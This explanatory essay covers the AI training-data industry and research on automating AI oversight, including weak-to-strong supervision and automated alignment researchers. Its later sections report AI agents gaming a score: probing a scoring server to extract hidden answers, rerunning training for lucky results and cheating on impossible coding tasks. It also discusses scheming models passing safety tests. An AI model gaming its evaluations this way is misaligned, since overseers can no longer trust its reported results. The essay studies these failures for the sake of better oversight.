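In 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the AI data industry, Mercor vice-president Chirag Mahapatra recalls when data work meant sorting spam or marking stop signs in photographs, which any diligent person could do. The comparisons used in RLHF came next. Mercor now hires MIT and Harvard PhDs and maths olympiad medallists to write out solutions and set grading standards.

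A developer now often buys a task, an environment where a model can attempt it, and a way to score the attempt. The environment may be a simulated company. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes Mercor teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants who play the staff of an invented firm. One firm was a mining company deciding whether to go into data centres. The team gets email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more documents. Another team then uses the documents to write requests that the model fails, known as stumpers, and a rubric for each.

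Other suppliers start from real records. Humanlaya, a Chinese company, looks for the emails and files of bankrupt firms that had about 100 staff at their peak. A record of one complete office task can sell in China for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a company that both licenses corporate data and builds simulated workplaces.

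Businesses also still pay for simple comparisons, especially for evaluation. Lambert notes that Chatbot Arena's parent company reached revenue of about $100 million a year within eight months of offering businesses side-by-side tests of models.

### From one rubric to thousands of verdicts

硅星人Pro gives the example of a boss who sends an assistant one line asking for help arranging to see someone in Shanghai next week. To turn this into a training task, a supplier builds a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system. The model has to use old messages to work out whom the boss wants to see, and the calendar to work out when they could meet. The simulated office has to respond when the model sends an email, and it has to return to its starting state after each attempt.

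A program can confirm that an email went out, but the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked an attachment. A well-planned trip also has to suit the boss and the guest. An expert therefore writes a rubric that breaks a good result down into separate criteria, 40 or 50 for some tasks and more than 100 for others. Other workers then grade the rubric, and some use it to write an ideal answer, called a golden output. The developer can then give the rubric to an AI judge, whose verdicts on each criterion add up to the reward.

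Whether the rubric is worth writing depends largely on the price of those verdicts. Suppose the expert spends eight hours on the task at $100 an hour and writes 50 criteria. If the model attempts the task 16 times in each of ten training rounds, its 160 attempts require 8,000 verdicts, one for each criterion on each attempt.

| | AI judge, one cent a verdict | Expert, one minute a verdict |
|---|---|---|
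| Writing the task and rubric | $800 | $800 |
| Making 8,000 verdicts | $80 | $13,333 |
| Total | $880 | $14,133 |

With $1 million, a developer could train on about 70 such tasks if experts did the grading, or more than 1,100 if an AI judge did. In the second case, $909,000 would still go to experts, who would decide what good work looks like while the judge did the repetitive grading.

However, the expert who wrote the rubric doesn't see the 8,000 verdicts. If the judge gives credit for half-met criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges often did, the model learns from the judge's mistakes as if they were the expert's judgments. Having an expert recheck a random 2% of the verdicts would take less than three hours and cost about $270. Some contractors grade chatbots' answers against rubrics, but there is no public information on how often developers use them to check an AI judge.

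### Pay and cancelled projects

*AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Most people earn far less. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45 an hour.

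A feature in 凤凰网 describes Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who had lost work to ChatGPT and found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour. She joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. She liked the job and was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. After two days the project stopped, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed. A later project paid $8 an hour less for almost the same work as the first, and she also had to make the model fail, without being given more time.

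Nearly all the workers in the feature said that projects demanded more as they went on, while allowing less time and paying less. People with such stories may have been more willing to talk to a reporter. The pressure affects the quality of the supervision as well as the workers. Chris, a television writer, switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions so that he would look faster, and worked those hours unpaid. A retail specialist's time limit for one task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write requests that they couldn't handle, then had another chatbot make the results sound human.

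The data companies forbid AI-written work because they sell verified human expertise, and they say they need the monitoring software to record hours accurately and catch cheating. Still, an unknown share of the "human" data that developers buy at expert prices is AI-written. When a developer mixes in human data to correct an AI judge's errors, as in the experiments on model collapse, the AI-written share weakens the correction.

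Spending can also rise while the care put into each rubric falls. Someone who has three and a half hours for a task that used to take eight will probably write down only the obvious criteria. Contractors usually don't know which company they are working for or what the data is for, which makes it harder for them to anticipate how a model might misuse a criterion.

### Substitutes and complements

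Two goods are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it increases demand, as with printers and ink. AI feedback is a substitute for a crowdworker's harm labels, as in Constitutional AI, but a complement to an expert's rubric, because a rubric is worth more when applying it costs $80 instead of $13,000.

The same purchase can involve both. A developer that buys 100,000 examples may rewrite them into 300,000, according to 硅星人Pro, which saves it from buying the other 200,000. The supplier then can't sell it the same material again and has to find experts in, say, another branch of law. Training environments may also replace some human feedback, since a model can practise in them without a person rating each attempt, but people still have to build them and set the tasks. Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, which makes such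 environments, suggests that it takes this possibility seriously.

DeepSeek says it now uses few human annotations for its judge. But a data supplier told 硅星人Pro that the company has staff whose job is to buy data, and people familiar with the company said that nine in ten of its researchers work on data. A developer can evidently cut back on human labels for its judge while spending heavily on other data.

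Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, and that this makes its staff better at their jobs. The salary figure probably excludes contractors, who do most of the human work and receive about two thirds of the revenue, so the comparison doesn't show that AI does more of the judging than people do.

The growth in revenue is good evidence against the simplest version of the displacement claim, in which developers stop paying people once a model can do the grading. But it doesn't prove that AI feedback caused the growth. AI companies' total spending rose over the same period, which could explain it, and spending on people might have grown even faster without AI labels. Mercor estimates that the leading laboratories have met only 2% to 5% of their need for data, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

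### Capability or oversight

Most of this money seems to go towards making models more capable. Foody says laboratories want "models that do economically valuable work". For GDPval, its test of professional tasks, OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. These industries aren't necessarily the ones where an AI's mistakes are hardest to notice or do the most harm.

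Buyers have also become stricter about results. Some now train a model with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is very low quality. This is sensible, but it favours data that raises a score the developer already tracks. Data that exposes a hidden fault might lower that score or leave it unchanged, and so look like a poor purchase.

Still, the same feedback can improve both capability and oversight. A lawyer's rubric for reviewing contracts helps train a model to do better legal work, and it also reveals a missing clause that a crowdworker would have overlooked. Some of Mercor's sales therefore count as better supervision, if the test is whether feedback reveals errors that people would otherwise have missed.

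The experts' own ability roughly limits that improvement. One worker said that writing tasks the models fail sounds easy but is really hard, and it should get harder as the models improve. The physicists whose answer keys marked GPT-6 Astra's correct solutions wrong were already experts, so hiring more people like them wouldn't by itself have solved the problem. Developing methods for supervising models that outperform experts takes research, which an order for rubrics doesn't directly pay for.

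No public budget separates spending on oversight from spending on other data. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of training a modern model after pretraining. Laboratories normally don't publish the instructions they give labellers, and contracts often restrict publication of the data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those instructions had the intended effect on the finished model.

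Lambert reports that AI laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They would have little reason to do so if AI labels could fully replace it, which counts against the view that AI feedback is displacing human feedback. But this secrecy keeps the data from outside researchers who might use it to develop better oversight. Buying their own is difficult, since a typical contract costs about $500,000 and suppliers prefer well-known customers with large budgets.

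### When a better method pays for itself

A company can spend more on experts and still have less reason to develop a better oversight method. Suppose a developer that uses only human labels loses $50 million a year to faulty products and wasted training runs caused by bad supervision. AI feedback reduces the loss to $20 million. A better method would reduce it to $5 million, but would cost $30 million to develop and would be out of date after a year.

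| Millions of dollars | Human labels alone | With AI feedback | With AI feedback and cheaper research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the better method | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Loss with it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from the method | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of developing it | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Net result of investing | +15 | −15 | +5 |

The developer invests when it has only human labels. AI feedback removes two thirds of the gain, so the developer drops the project, which is displacement in the strict sense. If AI also does enough of the research to cut the cost to $10 million, the developer invests.

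The developer in the middle column has a sound financial reason not to develop the method. It loses $20 million without the method, whereas developing it would have cost $35 million, including the remaining losses. If the method stayed useful for three years, however, it would save $45 million in total, and the developer would invest even at the original price. Fast-changing models therefore discourage this kind of research, unless the method carries over from one model to the next.

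The developer also has to know how much it loses by relying on AI feedback. A high acceptance rate can hide the loss, as it did with Zhou's self-judging model. Suppose the true loss is $40 million, but the developer sees only $20 million of it. It will turn down a method that costs $30 million and would have saved $35 million, because it expects to save at most $20 million. Occasional expert audits are valuable partly because they correct this estimate.

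A developer may also underinvest because other people bear some of the losses. Suppose it sees its own losses correctly, but its customers and the public lose another $40 million a year with AI feedback, through bad advice or insecure software, and would lose only $10 million with the better method. The better method would save everyone together $45 million and cost $30 million, but the developer doesn't invest because it counts only its own $15 million in savings.

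If the law made the developer pay for half of other people's losses, its gain would rise to $30 million and it would break even. If it had to pay for more than half, it would invest. Cheaper research could also lead it to invest without a change in the law, because the developer will pay for the method once it costs less than $15 million.

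## Anthropic's automated researchers: cheap AI work spent on oversight itself

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used AI in oversight work. In 2024, OpenAI gave human reviewers an AI assistant. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for new ways to supervise models, while people set the problem and checked the results.

### An assistant that finds bugs

People who rate code for RLHF miss many of its bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point them out. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and record what they had changed. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they already knew the bugs. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

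Contractors who reviewed the code themselves spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, yet CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of those errors, so this result is weak evidence of how well CriticGPT finds errors that everyone misses. But CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

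It sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors who started from its critiques removed some of these and still wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone.

Better critiques don't necessarily help people make better judgments. Jan Leike, who worked on CriticGPT at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, described a more direct test in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). People had to tell working programs from broken ones without running them. They did better on average with CriticGPT's help, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

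### Helping the supervisor, or trusting the student

Leike describes two approaches to supervising hard tasks. In the first, which he calls scalable oversight, AI helps people judge the work, as CriticGPT did. This relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, for both the person and the AI assistant. In the second, generalisation, developers train a model on tasks that people can supervise, counting on the training to carry over to tasks that people can't.

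In another experiment, OpenAI used AI feedback to make answers easier to check. One model was trained to write correct solutions to school maths problems, another to write convincing wrong ones, and a small model to tell them apart. As this training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution got better at spotting the wrong ones. People got worse at this when OpenAI trained a model only to be correct. However, the model that wrote the easily checked solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have.

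In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers study generalisation by training a strong model on a weak model's labels and comparing it with a copy trained on correct labels. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future AI that outperforms them. In OpenAI's original experiments, strong models trained this way often did much better than the weak ones on standard language tasks. They did only slightly better at predicting which chat answer people would prefer, which is the job of a reward model. Leike took this small improvement as some evidence that RLHF won't scale, although people don't make the same mistakes as small models.

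### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student a newer one with 4 billion. The task was again to pick the better of two chat answers. The researchers measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

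PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 64.6% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000 in model use and computing.

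Each agent had its own workspace and could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and decided for themselves what to try. Wen and colleagues gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also performed worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because they could no longer run a quick, small test before committing to a full experiment.

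One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher's label is on each example. It prompts the untrained student to choose between the answers, using several wordings and both answer orders, and combines the result with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 70% of the time on examples like this one, but the student gives A only a 20% chance. The odds for A are then (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8), or about 0.58, so the corrected label gives A a 37% chance. The method trains the student on the corrected labels, then uses the student's new predictions to correct them again.

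The agents weren't much cheaper than the people in total. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800, not counting their computing. But 800 hours of human work would cost $120,000. *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments, which may well be right. The people also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. So the result is better evidence that agents make a long search affordable than that they have better ideas.

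### Where the methods stopped working

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on tasks that the agents hadn't optimised for, adjusting settings but not the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging maths answers and 0.47 at judging code, about double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It depended heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

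A trial on a commercial model was less successful. The researchers adapted the 0.78 method to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it only as one of the best.) Sonnet's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they had the model choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They tested only one idea, so this disappointing first attempt doesn't settle whether the approach can work.

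The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs against tests to get the right labels. Some retrained with different random numbers and kept the luckiest result.

In one trick, agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the whole set and seeing whether the score rose or fell. With 1,000 test questions and a 20-point gap, one changed answer moves the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the correct label. The researchers disqualified these entries. When they tried to block the tricks, the agents found new ones, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight.

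### When nobody holds the answers

The PGR let the agents test hundreds of ideas without anyone having to judge each one, and a program-checked reward has the same advantage in training. Anthropic chose the problem because it could be scored automatically, and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as easy to score. Even weak-to-strong supervision can be scored this way only in the laboratory, where researchers have the correct labels. People supervising a model that knew more than they did wouldn't have those labels, so they couldn't calculate the PGR.

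Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this makes automated research risky even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They are most concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether an honesty test really measures honesty, or whether many reassuring experiments together show that a model is safe.

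Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the obvious errors but only one of the subtle ones. The review raises the share of errors that are subtle from about a tenth to nearly half. Training the agent on the reviewers' approval raises that share further, because it discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and in the future their arguments may be too strange for people to follow.

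Combining the results is a problem even when each one is sound. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that would let a scheming model pass them all, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 9%. Agents built on the same model are likely to share assumptions, much as AI judges share mistakes.

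Other sciences eventually correct such errors by testing ideas and discarding those that fail. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel, after experiments and a better theory. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may learn of the mistake only after deploying the model.

Bowkis and colleagues see the same two ways forward as Leike but find problems with both. Developers can't confirm that training has generalised to a task if they can't judge the task. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones leaves some that still need judgment, and existing methods can't reliably recombine answers whose errors are related. Most of their argument is theoretical, and the current failures they cite, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, are often still easy to catch.

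Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks developers only have to align a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Researchers could follow such a model's work because it is in their own field. They could also have models try many ideas, to make up for poor taste, and replicate the most interesting results. Replication would catch accidents, but it wouldn't help much if the replicating models shared the same false assumption. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) points out that people can, and usually do, judge both a piece of research and the process behind it.

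Leike also admits that Anthropic has made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. This matters for the displacement claim, since a company can lack a better oversight method because it tried to develop one and failed.

### Choosing problems with a test

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner responded to Bowkis and colleagues in August by choosing ten failures that already have benchmarks, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods for a small open model, using three to five benchmarks to measure progress. The best method for each failure also reduced it on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains persisted on models up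 to 4.7 times larger.

The agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding computing. Their methods beat those proposed by 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts. Yueh-Han and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

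A method can do damage that even objective benchmarks don't detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed general ability, but their check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning models scored lower than before, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which won. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same training in the hope of a lucky score.

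In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet had been optimising for the same audit, so the 65% probably overstates the quality of its work.

### Making an expert's reviews go further

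Experts can judge some open-ended work well but can't read enough of it to train a model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a way to train models with a limited number of expert reviews. They trained a small Qwen model to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A cheap judge, built from the same model as the one being trained, did most of the grading. The researchers periodically updated the judge using written expert reviews of the latest work, with stronger Claude models standing in for the experts.

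The percentages below are shares of the improvement that each model made when the expert graded everything.

| How the judge used expert reviews | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance in its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

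The judge could also recover the full improvement for stories, but that took a third as many reviews as having the expert grade everything. The experts' reasons mattered as well as their scores. When Ye and Benton trained the story judge on scores alone, the writer learned to exploit it within 200 steps of each update.

This would still be expensive with human experts. Having the expert grade everything took on the order of 100,000 reviews, so a tenfold reduction leaves about 10,000. At half an hour per review and $100 an hour, they would cost $500,000. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and human experts might disagree with each other more than a single model does with itself. Their approach also needs an expert who can recognise good work, so it doesn't cover the cases that most worry Bowkis and colleagues.

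### Has oversight research shrunk?

OpenAI is the most obvious example of a company cutting back. In July 2023, it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to supervise AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. CriticGPT and the first weak-to-strong experiments came out of this team. In May 2024, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised 20%.

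This happened while AI labels were becoming cheap and common, but there is no public evidence that the labels were the reason. Leike complained about competing with products for computing power. The team also depended on AI feedback for its experiments, so cheaper feedback should have made its work easier.

Some of the research moved elsewhere. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and Anthropic's April study. The UK government also funds research through the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute runs. In February 2026, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That total, roughly $36 million, would cover about nine days of Mercor's payments to its contractors. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries,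 and the fund offers up to £1 million to a researcher.

Stephen McAleese (not the CriticGPT researcher) estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Oversight is only part of that field, and such counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher. If the estimates are roughly right, the field grew while AI feedback spread, though far more slowly than spending on training data. Growing alarm about powerful models could explain the increase even if cheap AI labels contributed nothing, and the field might have grown faster without those labels.

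The effect of cheap AI work is easier to see in the agent studies, since few laboratories would pay people for 800 hours of trial and error on one small problem. Cheap AI work could also reduce the number of people doing this research. Leike mentions an informal poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The choice was hypothetical, and Wen and colleagues hope agents will instead free people to work on vaguer and riskier questions. They expect the main shortage to be of good tests that agents can pursue without gaming them. The tricks agents used in their experiment suggest that designing those tests will take a lot of human work.
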